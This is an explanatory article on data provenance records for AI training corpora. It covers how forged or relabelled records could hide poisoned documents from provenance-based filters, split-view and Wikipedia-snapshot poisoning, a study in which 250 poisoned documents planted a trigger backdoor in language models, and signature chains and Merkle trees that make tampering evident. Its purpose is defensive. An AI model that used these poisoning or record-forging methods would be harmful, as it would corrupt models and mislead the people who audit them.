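# Data provenance records as a security risk: tampering and information leakage

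## What a provenance record contains and who relies on it

Data provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from, what people and programs did to it afterwards, and who was responsible at each point. The word comes from archives and the art trade, where it means the papers that trace a manuscript or painting to its earlier owners. In computing, it applies to files, database tables and, more recently, the large collections of text and images that companies use to train AI models. When a model gives dangerous medical advice, its developers want to know which documents it learned the advice from, who supplied them and what else came from the same supplier. Good provenance lets them look this up, so anyone who has slipped harmful documents into the collection has a reason to falsify the record.

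A provenance record states where a piece of data came from, or describes one operation on it, including who did it and when. The records for one data item, in chronological order, form its provenance chain. Capture refers to when and how a person or program first writes a record.

### Provenance, lineage, documentation and logs

Definitions of provenance differ in breadth. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* standard (2013) includes all the people, institutions and activities that helped to produce, influence or deliver a thing. The *provenance* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives several definitions. One covers the whole chronology of origin, ownership, location and changes, and can also include the personnel involved, while another covers only metadata about the source. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of training data for language models, Hohensinner,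 Mutlu and colleagues (2026) use "provenance" for the origin and creation of data and "lineage" for its transformation over time, and they call it a mistake to treat the words as synonyms. However, the definition they quote at the start of that passage uses the broader sense, covering "the origins and processing of data".

The broad sense of provenance is more useful for security, because an attacker can alter a document at any step after it arrives. Data lineage is the flow of data through systems, such as which table fed another or which filter a file went through. Provenance includes that flow and also who is responsible for each step.

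A dataset's descriptive documentation differs from a provenance record. It describes the collection as a whole, so that users can judge what biases a model might pick up from it or how far results might generalise. *IndustryLLM* (2026), on a language model for industrial procurement, includes an unusually frank example. Its source table lists about 25 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of a corpus of roughly 100 billion as "filtered open web", and identifies the information missing for that portion, including the raw volume, the cutoff date and the details of deduplication. This is helpful, but nobody could use the table to find out who supplied a particular document.

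Ordinary access logs record each time a user or program opened a file, but not what came of it. If a program reads file A and then writes file B, the log doesn't show whether B contains anything from A. *PROV-DM* gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint in the same session, but the painting does not derive from it. Alam and Wang (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement*, describe systems that build provenance from events in the operating system's kernel, which need extra mechanisms to turn groups of these events back into operations that a person would recognise.

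### The PROV model

W3C's model has three types of thing. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a dataset. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened. A handful of relations connect them: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, one entity *was derived from* another, an activity *was associated with* an agent, and one agent *acted on behalf of* another.

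W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an example in which a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures and retrieves the chart's provenance. The record describes one activity that composed regional totals from a government dataset and a list of regions, and a later activity that drew the chart from those totals. Derek was the agent in both, acting for a company called Chart Generators Inc. Betty can use the record to identify which steps could have introduced the error and whom to ask.

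A provenance record can be drawn as a provenance graph, a network of data items, operations and responsible parties. By convention, its arrows point from later things to earlier ones. The graph contains no cycles, because nothing can be derived from something that was made from it.

Under PROV's "fixed aspects" definition, a web page that changes every month is an entity, and so is each version of it. All the versions share an address, so the address alone does not identify which version a crawler downloaded.

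PROV also has no way to test whether its statements are true. Two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both are valid PROV, according to the documentation for prov, a software library for writing such statements. The standard provides a way to record who wrote a set of statements and when, called "provenance of provenance", but readers must decide for themselves whether to believe the writer.

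### What real records hold

PROV does not prescribe which details go into a record, and practice varies a good deal. Web crawlers commonly store pages in the WARC format. ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017) requires every record to include an identifier, a length, a date and a record type. It also defines a field for the page's address and optional fields for the server's IP address and a fingerprint of the content.

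A sample record from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes bulk copies of the web, contains the address of a health provider's page on emergency services, a timestamp (15:30:35 UTC on 4 December 2013), the content type and a length of 5,765 bytes. It is a "conversion" record, which accompanies plain text extracted from the page. According to *DOWARC*, a formal vocabulary for web archiving, records of that type have no field for the server's address. So a team that downloads only the extracted text, the convenient choice for training a language model, starts with less provenance information than the crawler had. The team can recover the rest with some work, because the index fields in Skeptric's *Common Crawl Index Athena* include the fetch time, the content fingerprint, and the archive file and byte position of the original.

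Records of later processing tend to hold more. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, list what a team should save about training data: its source, the collector and date of collection, the criteria for including or excluding items, and each preprocessing step and round of labelling, nearly all with a person and a date attached. When they captured provenance for a toy regression model, the resulting graph also contained the exact Python version with its build date, several directory paths, and start and end times about 38 seconds apart. These details are included because someone trying to reproduce the run might need them, though few have to do with the data.

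Industry is still settling on common fields. OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, announced a committee to define them, with Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat among its backers. OASIS released a first draft for public comment in May 2026 (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

### Hashes, signatures and poisoning

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the string has 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string. Changing a dose in the text from 5 mg to 8 mg produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct another file that matches the original string. A team can therefore store the hash at capture and recompute it a year later to check whether the file is still the same. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance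 from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises dataset publishers to attach a hash to all raw data and downloaders to discard whatever fails the check. A match shows only that the file is the same as the one that was hashed, not that its contents are true. An attacker who can overwrite both the file and the stored hash will pass the check.

A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds a particular key. The signer has two matching keys, a private one kept secret and a public one shared openly. Software computes the signature from the record and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key was used and that the record is unaltered. People rely on a certificate authority, a trusted third party, to confirm whose key it is. NSA recommends that organisations sign original data and that whoever revises the data signs the revision.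 Signatures have limits similar to those of hashes. An employee, or a thief who has the key, can sign a false record. Signing each record also doesn't reveal whether a whole record has been removed, so engineers use Merkle trees and transparency logs to detect removals.

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The model might recommend a wrong dose to everyone, or only when a question contains a phrase the attacker chose. Poisoning can be cheap. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. NSA puts the cost of enough control for effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many cases and $60 in some. It also cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing their edits just before its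 scheduled snapshots. These figures come from 2023 investigations, so the prices may have changed, but neither method needs much sophistication.

### An invented example: a medical text corpus

The following corpus is invented. A company wants to fine-tune a language model, that is, to train an existing model further on a specialised collection, so that it can answer medical questions. It gathers 100,000 documents, counted as they arrive:

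- 80,000 from a web crawl
- 15,000 from a commercial vendor, in 30 batches of 500
- 5,000 from a hospital that asked not to be named

The company removes duplicates, a contractor labels the documents by topic and reliability, and the company fine-tunes the model on the result.

At the level of deliveries, the provenance graph starts from 32 source entities: one crawl, 30 vendor batches and one hospital transfer. Each had its own import activity, which generated a stored copy. A single deduplication activity used all 32 copies and generated one corpus. The labelling activity, with the contractor as its agent, used that corpus and generated a labelled one. Fine-tuning used the labelled corpus and the existing model, and generated the medical model. The other agents are the vendor, the hospital and the company's own staff, who ran everything except the labelling. Following the arrows from the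 medical model leads through fine-tuning, labelling and deduplication, where the path splits into 32 branches, one for each source.

A graph this coarse stops being much use at that fork. After deduplication, the 32 deliveries are one corpus, and unless each document keeps its own record, nobody can tell which delivery a given text came from. Recording every document at import, deduplication and labelling would produce up to 300,000 records. If the same article turned up in the crawl and in a vendor batch, deduplication keeps only one copy, and its record should name both origins.

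The company's record for the import of the vendor's seventeenth batch looks like this.

| Field | Value (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Record number | 0017 |
| Activity | Import of a delivery |
| Supplier | Vendor V |
| Source address | Vendor's file server, folder /outgoing/clinical/batch-17 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:16:52 UTC |
| User | mkessler, on behalf of the data team |
| Host | ingest-02 |
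| Software version | Import script 2.3.1, Python 3.12 |
| Parameters | Convert to plain text; remove patient names |
| Hash as received | SHA-256, 7be1…c40d (shortened) |
| Hash as stored | SHA-256, 52fa…09e3 (shortened) |
| Storage location | /corpora/med/raw/vendor/batch-17 |

In PROV's terms, the batch as received and the batch as stored are two entities because the import changed the files. Each has its own hash. The import is the activity, and the vendor, the user, the data team and the script are agents. The record has no signature.

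### Who reads the records

The company's training team reads provenance records to decide which data to train on and which to remove later. If reviewers find poisoned documents in batch 17, the team can drop that batch's 500 documents, or 0.5% of the corpus. If the record named only the vendor, the team would have to either keep the poisoned documents or drop 15% of the corpus. The NSA also wants the team to verify the provenance database's certificate at every training run, and to abort the run and audit the database if the check fails.

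A clinic deciding whether to buy the model faces a simpler choice, but usually has less information. NSA advises such customers to consider demanding formal certification that the data and models they buy are free from known compromised data, and to be cautious about models without such assurances. The certification is only as reliable as the records the company checked before signing it.

Auditors are authorised to check the records and to read some or all of the fields that others cannot see. They decide whether the company did what it says it did. A PROV record can include the plan for an activity, such as the contractor's labelling instructions, which auditors can compare with the recorded steps.

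Regulators rely on provenance records to check whether a company followed the law. Hohensinner and colleagues point to growing pressure on developers from the EU's AI Act and its data protection rules, which include a person's right to have their data erased. If a patient invokes that right, provenance can locate the documents about them, but it cannot remove those documents from a model already trained on them. The survey found no general method for doing so.

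Incident investigators start from the damage. Alam and Wang describe a burglar who fakes a signal from a smart home's motion detector. The signal switches the house to "home" mode, which turns on the light, which opens the window. An analyst can trace the graph back from the open window to the false signal. With the medical corpus, an investigator would trace a bad answer to the documents that plausibly caused it, then to batch 17, and then forward to any other model that used the batch. Tracing the answer to the documents is the least reliable step, because a model's parameters contain no pointers to its training data.

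### How a record does harm

All of these readers act on statements that somebody else wrote, so the more they trust a false record, the more it misleads them. NSA warns that a malicious actor who modifies metadata puts the AI system's security at risk. In the example, if someone changed only the supplier field of record 0017 from Vendor V to the hospital, 500 documents would stay in the corpus when the team later purged everything from the vendor. The hash of the documents would still match, because the documents had not changed.

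An accurate record can also do harm by revealing sensitive information. Anyone who reads record 0017 learns a user account, a machine name, the exact version of a script and the folder where the company keeps its raw medical texts. The record for the hospital's delivery has the same fields, and its supplier field contains the name that the hospital asked the company to keep confidential.

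## How false provenance records let poisoned data through

Changing the supplier on a provenance record helps an attacker only if a person or program uses that field to decide what to train on. A reviewer might use it to remove a supplier's documents, for example. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM (2017), described a filter that uses records of origin to find poisoned data and remove it before training, which the team believed was the first of its kind. To get poisoned data past such a filter, an attacker can try to disguise the data or can falsify its recorded origin instead.

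### Testing the data source by source

The filter relies on poisoned data being concentrated in particular sources. An attacker rarely controls every source that feeds a training set, but may well control all of one, such as a hijacked sensor or a dishonest supplier. A single poisoned item usually changes a model too little to measure, but all the data from one bad source may together change it measurably.

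The main version of the filter is for partly trusted data, some of which people have checked by hand or collected under controlled conditions.

1. Set the trusted data aside to use as a test.
2. Pick a field in the provenance records, such as the device, the user account or the supplier, and sort the remaining data by it. All the data that share one recorded origin form a segment.
3. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data minus one segment.
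4. Score both models on the trusted data. If the model trained without the segment does better, discard the segment permanently.
5. Move on to the next segment, using whatever data are left.

The number of training runs grows with the number of segments. An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests data points individually and needs at least one training run for each. For the medical corpus, RONI would have to test 100,000 documents, while testing by segment would cover 32 deliveries.

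For cases where nobody can vouch for any of the data, the team proposed splitting every segment at random into a training half and an evaluation half. When the filter tests a segment, it also leaves that segment's evaluation half out of the scoring, because otherwise a compromised supplier could influence the evaluation of its own data.

In a small simulation, a model learned to divide points on a line into two classes, with the correct boundary at 0. Thirty mislabelled points pulled the learned boundary to 2.84, and removing them from training brought it back to −0.20. But the corrected model scored lower than the poisoned one, 78% against 82%, when the evaluation data still contained poison from the same source, because its predictions no longer matched the false labels. When that source's points were removed from the evaluation data too, the score rose from 82% to 93%. Only the provenance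 records link the poisoned training points to the poisoned evaluation points, so filtering both sets depends on the records even more heavily than filtering the training data alone.

### What the experiments found

The team ran its main tests on support vector machines, a type of classifier much simpler than a language model, using data from simulated devices. One setup had ten honest devices and two compromised ones, with 200 poisoned points in a training set of 1,000. With no defence, the poison cut accuracy by about 20% on average. The filter needed at least 120 trusted points to improve on having no defence. With 280, the resulting model performed almost as well as one trained only on clean data. In a second attack, against a classifier that told handwritten 4s from 0s, 90 trusted points were enough to help a great deal.

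Results depended on how much data each device supplied and how many devices the attacker controlled. These are four of the 21 combinations the team reported, with an improved version of RONI for comparison. The task had two classes, so random guessing would achieve 50%.

| Points per device | Devices compromised | Clean data only | No defence | Provenance filter | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
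| 10 | 20% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 50.6% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 50 | 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 70 | 70% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 50.0% |

In the second row, the filter did worse than no filter. The team warned that discarding a segment by mistake can be very harmful, so users need to choose segment sizes carefully. The third row is hard to reconcile with another of their runs, at 100 points per device, where neither method helped once the attacker controlled half the devices, so the exact figures probably don't deserve much weight.

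The tests also favored the filter, because every compromised device sent only poisoned data and every honest one sent only clean data. The team tested the version for wholly untrusted data only in the small simulation. Throughout, the team assumed that nobody could forge a provenance record, and relied on other researchers' systems to guarantee this.

Even with truthful records, the comparison in step 4 can miss poisoned data that barely affects the average. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars in a collection of about 9,600 traffic recordings. The trained model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The preprint tested only one compact model, with three runs per setting, and the 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training data. But the arithmetic holds for any classifier. Trucks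 made up under 3% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

Scoring each class separately would expose Dahme's attack. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, so this scoring would not reveal it unless the test data happened to contain the trigger. Provenance records help mainly after somebody has found the backdoor by other means and wants to remove all data from the same source.

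Later researchers have used provenance against poisoning in other ways. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, another paper by the IBM team, covers attackers who tamper with sensor readings. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes and England (2021) proposed cryptographic manifests for datasets, software and models instead of statistical detection of poison. *UTrace* (2024) is an example of poisoning traceback, which tries to trace a model's misbehaviour to the source of the data responsible.

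### How relabelling dilutes the poison

Suppose that 250 of the 500 documents in the vendor's seventeenth batch are poisoned, and that the company keeps a provenance record for each document. If the records are true, the batch is a segment that is half poisoned, and discarding it removes 0.5% of the corpus. Now suppose the attacker leaves the 250 poisoned documents unchanged but alters their records so that they appear to come from the web crawl. The crawl segment grows from 80,000 documents to 80,250, and the poisoned documents make up 0.31% of their segment instead of 50%, a drop by a factor of about 160.

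The attacker could choose other false origins, with different results.

| Recorded origin of the 250 poisoned documents | Size of segment | Poisoned share | Corpus lost by discarding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's batch 17 (true) | 500 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Hospital | 5,250 | 4.8% | 5.25% |
| Spread over the other 29 vendor batches | 508 or 509 each | 1.6% to 1.8% | 14.75% for all 29 |
| Web crawl | 80,250 | 0.31% | 80.25% |

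Step 4 of the filter in effect compares the harm done by the poison with the value of the clean data in the same segment. Discarding batch 17 removes only 250 good documents, but discarding the crawl removes 80,000, and a model fine-tuned on the remaining fifth of the corpus would very probably score worse. The filter would then keep the crawl, including the poison. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Baracaldo and colleagues never tested their filter with forged records.

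If the company records only whole deliveries, the attacker has to relabel all of batch 17. That makes little difference, because 250 documents in 80,500 is still 0.31%. Redaction can cause a similar dilution without an attacker, for instance when someone merges the 30 batches into one entry for the vendor.

Relabelling the poison as the hospital's could do more damage than the table shows. The company knows exactly who supplied the hospital's documents, so they are an obvious choice for the trusted set. Poison recorded under the hospital's name would then skip the filter and corrupt the test that the filter applies to everything else. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that a single poisoned item in the supposedly clean set was enough to defeat a leading detector, though not the IBM one. People who sorted the images by hand missed many poisoned ones, so manual checking doesn't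 guarantee a clean set. If the company doesn't treat the hospital as trusted, the attacker may still be satisfied, because the filter might throw out 5,000 good documents and the company might drop an innocent supplier.

Inspecting documents is no reliable substitute for knowing where they came from. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poison that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They report that a defender cannot filter it out even when told exactly how they placed it. They recommend supplementing such defences with audits of the trained model and methods that examine its internals. Removing everything that came from the source of the poison should also work, since nobody has to recognise the individual documents, but the company needs to know which source that was.

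### Why dilution does not weaken the attack

Hiding poisoned documents in a larger dataset would matter less if the larger dataset also weakened their effect. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested something close to this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

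Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents mattered far more than their percentage of the training data.

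Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the medical corpus. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger appeared, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and the amount of clean data had little effect.

The figure of 250 applies only to the gibberish backdoor, which is easy to measure but of little use to an attacker who wants a model to recommend a wrong dose. A subtler behaviour might need more documents or fewer. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that normally follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Models of 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards. Still, the results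 suggest that a forger who moves 250 poisoned documents from a segment of 500 to one of 80,250 makes them harder to find without reducing the damage they do to the model.

### Seven ways to falsify provenance

*Provenance Threat Modeling* (Hambolu, Yu and colleagues, 2017) sorts attacks on provenance into four classes taken from network security: interruption, fabrication, interception and modification. *Security Approaches for Data Provenance in the Internet of Things* (Faraj, Megías and Garcia-Alfaro, 2024) uses a finer list and compares 40 published papers against it. Most of the papers cover forged and modified records, but not replayed records, dropped records or tampering with the order of a chain. None meets all the security requirements in the review.

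Defenders of a training corpus need to know what an attacker must control to carry out each falsification and what evidence it would leave.

| Falsification | What the attacker must control | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | The place where the company stores its records, and the author's key if there is a signature | Backups that differ; other fields that no longer fit |
| Inserting a record | The record store, and the supposed author's key if there is a signature | No matching login, transfer or invoice for the invented step |
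| Deleting a record from the middle | The record store | A gap in the numbering; one step's output hash differs from the next step's input hash |
| Cutting off the end of a chain | The chain, and a copy of the data as they were at the cut | None in the shortened chain; only a later copy or a count held elsewhere |
| Replaying an old record | A copy of a genuine record and a way to submit it, but no key | A repeated record number or an old date; a hash that doesn't fit, if the data are different |
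| Lying at capture | The person, program or supplier behind the first record | None in the records; only outside evidence such as delivery notes or server logs |
| Changing the data behind a true record | The web address or folder that holds the data, but not the records | A hash that doesn't match, if somebody stored one at capture and checks it |

To edit a record convincingly, an attacker has to keep its fields consistent with each other and find every backup. If the attacker only changes the supplier in record 0017 to the web crawl, the source address still points to the vendor's file server and the storage location still contains "vendor/batch-17". Insiders have an advantage because they may know which inconsistencies their colleagues look for.

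*The Case of the Fake Picasso* (Hasan, Sion and Winslett, 2009) gives examples of insertion and deletion from outside computing. A crook who wants to sell an unlicensed company's drugs needs to add respectable middlemen to the drugs' history. A farmer with a sick cow wants to remove the record showing that it once lived on his feedlot. In the medical corpus, the equivalents would be adding an invented clinical review that approved the poisoned batch and removing a genuine one that rejected it.

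Deleting records from the end of a provenance chain is harder to detect than removing one from the middle, because the shortened chain was once complete and correct. Suppose a reviewer removes the 250 poisoned documents and records the removal. If the attacker restores the previous version of the corpus and deletes the reviewer's record, every remaining hash still matches. Hasan and colleagues concede that technical means alone cannot prevent this when the attacker has the chain and the right accomplice, though their scheme links signatures to expose other kinds of rewriting.

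In a replay, the attacker reuses a record that was true of other data or at an earlier time. If the attacker presented batch 16's record with batch 17's documents, anyone who compared the hashes would find a mismatch. An outdated drug guideline resubmitted with its own old record would pass that comparison because the hashes match, and only the date or the record number would look wrong.

Lying when provenance is first captured leaves the least evidence. If the employee who imports batch 17 falsely enters "web crawl" as the supplier, all the later records will build on that entry and agree with it. A signature would prove only who made the entry. The same problem arises later if a company invents the log of a training run. Hasan and colleagues left the problem of ensuring capture to future work, and pointed out that an intruder who takes over a machine's operating system can bypass any provenance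 software running in it.

Some provenance fields are harder to falsify than others. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a tweet: an attacker may break into an account and post from it, but the platform records which account the tweet came from. For the vendor's batches, the company's own server log of who connected is better evidence of origin than a label the vendor typed. A team sorting its data by a provenance field should prefer one that its suppliers cannot write to.

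### True records, changed data

The attack in the last row of the table requires no access to the records. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten image datasets that publishers release as lists of web addresses with captions, because the image files are too large or too legally risky to distribute. After an attacker buys an expired domain on such a list, the list still gives the true origin of every image, but the attacker now controls the images at that domain. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different things at the same address.

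The $60 that the NSA quotes would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. The $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its publishers took nearly a year to build it, and some of the domains expired during that time.

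Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a local copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its images, or 0.00025% of the total, and leaving the captions unchanged. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. It made an image filter label a chosen picture as explicit more than 90% of the time. To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

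The natural defence is the hash check that the NSA recommends for published datasets, but it also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons. Site owners resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, and any of these changes the hash. The researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of these were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small visual changes, would keep many of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

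Six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

Hashes also cannot detect poison that was already present when the data was captured. A well-timed Wikipedia edit puts poison into a snapshot whose origin, date and hash are all correct. Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be captured to within about 30 minutes in most cases. Of the bad edits that editors reverted, roughly a third stayed up for more than an hour. Of the 35 other language editions the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, although bans and limits on editing would keep real attackers well below the theoretical rates. The remedy is to delay the release of snapshots. If Wikipedia held each one for a day and applied its trusted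 moderators' corrections before release, it would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes.

### Whether it has happened

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a real case of poisoned training data hidden behind forged provenance. The nearest thing to a systematic search is by Carlini and colleagues, who looked for expired domains that had changed both their owner and their images since a dataset's release. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, owned by a speculator showing advertisements, and none in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M. They also knew of no real poisoning of any web-scale dataset at the time.

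Poisoning without forged records is better documented. Paudice and colleagues (2018) wrote that attackers had already used poisoning or related methods against spam filters and antivirus programs. Twitter users, posting openly from their own accounts, taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist language. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a more recent case, in which Microsoft found 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies instructing AI assistants to remember and favour particular brands. These prompts targeted the assistants' memory, not their training data.

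The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because a successful forgery looks like ordinary data with an ordinary history. An investigator could expose it only by comparing the records with something the attacker had not also changed.

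## Making provenance records tamper-evident

An attacker who controls a company's record store can rewrite any field in it, but cannot sign a record without the signer's private key. If everyone who handles a dataset signs their own entry, and each signature also covers the one before it, then rewriting an old entry undetected also requires the keys of everyone who signed after it. Such records are tamper-evident, meaning that people can still alter them, but anyone who checks the signatures will notice.

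### A chain of signatures

Hasan and colleagues designed a chain of this kind for documents that pass between organisations that may not trust one another. Each entry covers what one user did to the document. It includes a checksum, which the user's software computes like this:

```
Cᵢ = S_Uᵢ( hash(Uᵢ, Wᵢ, hash(Dᵢ), publicᵢ, Iᵢ) | Cᵢ₋₁ )
```

- i is the entry's position in the chain, Cᵢ is its checksum, and Cᵢ₋₁ is the checksum of the entry before it.
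- Uᵢ identifies the user.
- Wᵢ describes what the user did, in encrypted form.
- Dᵢ is the document after the change, and hash(Dᵢ) is its hash.
- publicᵢ is an optional certificate containing the user's public key.
- Iᵢ holds the keys that let authorised auditors decrypt the hidden fields.
- S_Uᵢ(…) is a signature over whatever is in the brackets, made with the user's private key.
- The bar | joins two strings end to end.

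To check entry i, an auditor hashes its fields, joins the previous checksum to the hash, and uses the user's public key to test whether Cᵢ is a valid signature of the combined value. The auditor doesn't have to decrypt the fields, because the checksum covers their encrypted form.

Suppose the vendor's seventeenth batch in the medical corpus has this invented chain.

| Entry | User | What the user did | Documents the hash covers |
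|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kessler, data team | Imported the batch | 500 as stored |
| 2 | Okafor, pharmacist | Tested 50 documents and found 3 wrong doses | The same 500 |
| 3 | Labelling contractor | Added labels | 500 with labels |
| 4 | Lindqvist, reviewer | Removed 250 poisoned documents | The remaining 250 |

An attacker wants to hide the poison and has several options. The next table gives the result of the auditor's check on each entry.

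| What the attacker does | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes Okafor's "3" to "0" | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Does the same and signs again with Okafor's key | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Deletes entry 2 | passes | gone | fails | passes |
| Deletes entry 4 and restores the 500 labelled documents | passes | passes | passes | gone |
| Deletes entries 3 and 4 and restores the 500 unlabelled documents | passes | passes | gone | gone |

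If the attacker changes only the fields in entry 2, those fields no longer match the entry's checksum. Entry 3 still passes because the contractor signed over Okafor's checksum, which hasn't changed. With Okafor's key, the attacker can give entry 2 a new valid checksum, but then entry 3 fails because the contractor signed over the old one. Repairing entry 3 requires the contractor's key and breaks entry 4, and repairing that requires Lindqvist's key.

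Okafor could try the same thing herself. Hasan and colleagues give the example of Dr Mallory, who misreads a patient's tests and later wants to change his diagnosis in her records before a malpractice suit. He has his own key, but the next doctor's signature already covers his original entry.

In the last two rows, the attacker cuts off the end of the chain and no check fails. The attacker needs no keys, only an earlier copy of the documents. Hasan and colleagues recommend storing each change in a reversible form, so that auditors can undo the changes one by one and compare hashes at each stage. But anyone who can decrypt the stored changes could also use them to rebuild the earlier copy needed for this attack.

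### What the chain guarantees

Hasan and colleagues claim the following, on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash:

- An attacker acting alone cannot add or remove entries at the start or in the middle of a chain.
- Two attackers working together cannot insert entries between their own in somebody else's name. Once an honest user has signed a later entry, they also cannot remove other people's entries from between their own.
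- Users cannot deny entries that they signed.
- Nobody can attach a document's chain to a different document, or change a document without adding an entry.

In each case, an attacker can still take the forbidden action, but the next audit will reveal it. Poisoned data used in training before that audit will already have affected the model. Some attacks on the document itself may also go unnoticed until an auditor with access to every hidden field undoes the recorded changes back to an empty document.

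The guarantees do not cover cutting off the end of a chain or failing to record a step. They also do not cover destroying the whole chain, or memorising parts of a document and typing them out elsewhere. Hasan and colleagues considered these last two threats minor in many settings because buyers would already be suspicious of, for example, a cow with no history. That suspicion only helps if buyers refuse the cow. A training team similarly needs to exclude documents that arrive without a chain, or an attacker will strip the chain off.

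### What it costs

On a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4, one signature took 1.5 milliseconds, and Hasan and colleagues reported that the system slowed typical workloads by 1% to 13%. The slowdown was 32% to 42% when programs only appended 1 or 4 kilobytes at a time to existing files. It was even higher for thousands of very small files, but fell below 50% as the files grew. Keeping the chains in memory and copying them to disk at intervals reduced the slowdown on a write-heavy university workload from just under 36% to about 6.5%, but a crash would presumably lose the latest entries.

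These figures date from 2009. Today's processors compute signatures much faster, although the 1024-bit keys in those tests are now too short to be safe. Even at the 2009 speed, signing all 300,000 records that the medical corpus might generate would take only 7.5 minutes. Issuing keys to every employee, contractor and supplier and keeping them safe is probably a greater burden than computing the signatures.

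Checking long chains also takes time, so the researchers proposed a variant in which each entry has several checksums, each linked to a different earlier entry. An auditor can then skip from one labelling step to the next, for instance, and verify only those entries.

### A Merkle tree over 100,000 documents

If every document has its own signed chain, an attacker can still delete a document together with its chain, and every remaining chain will pass verification. To detect this, the company needs a check that covers the whole collection. It could sign a list of all 100,000 document hashes, but checking one document would then require the entire list, which is 3.2 megabytes at 32 bytes per hash. With a Merkle tree, checking one document requires only about half a kilobyte.

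To build the tree, the company's software does the following:

1. Hash each document together with its record. These 100,000 hashes are the leaves.
2. Join the leaves in pairs and hash each pair, which gives 50,000 hashes.
3. Repeat with the new hashes, adding a filler value wherever there is an odd one out. The numbers run 25,000, 12,500, 6,250, 3,125, 1,563, 782, 391, 196, 98, 49, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1.
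4. Sign the last hash, called the root.

Pairing takes 17 rounds, because 100,000 lies between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). Changing, adding or removing any document changes the root, as does swapping two different documents.

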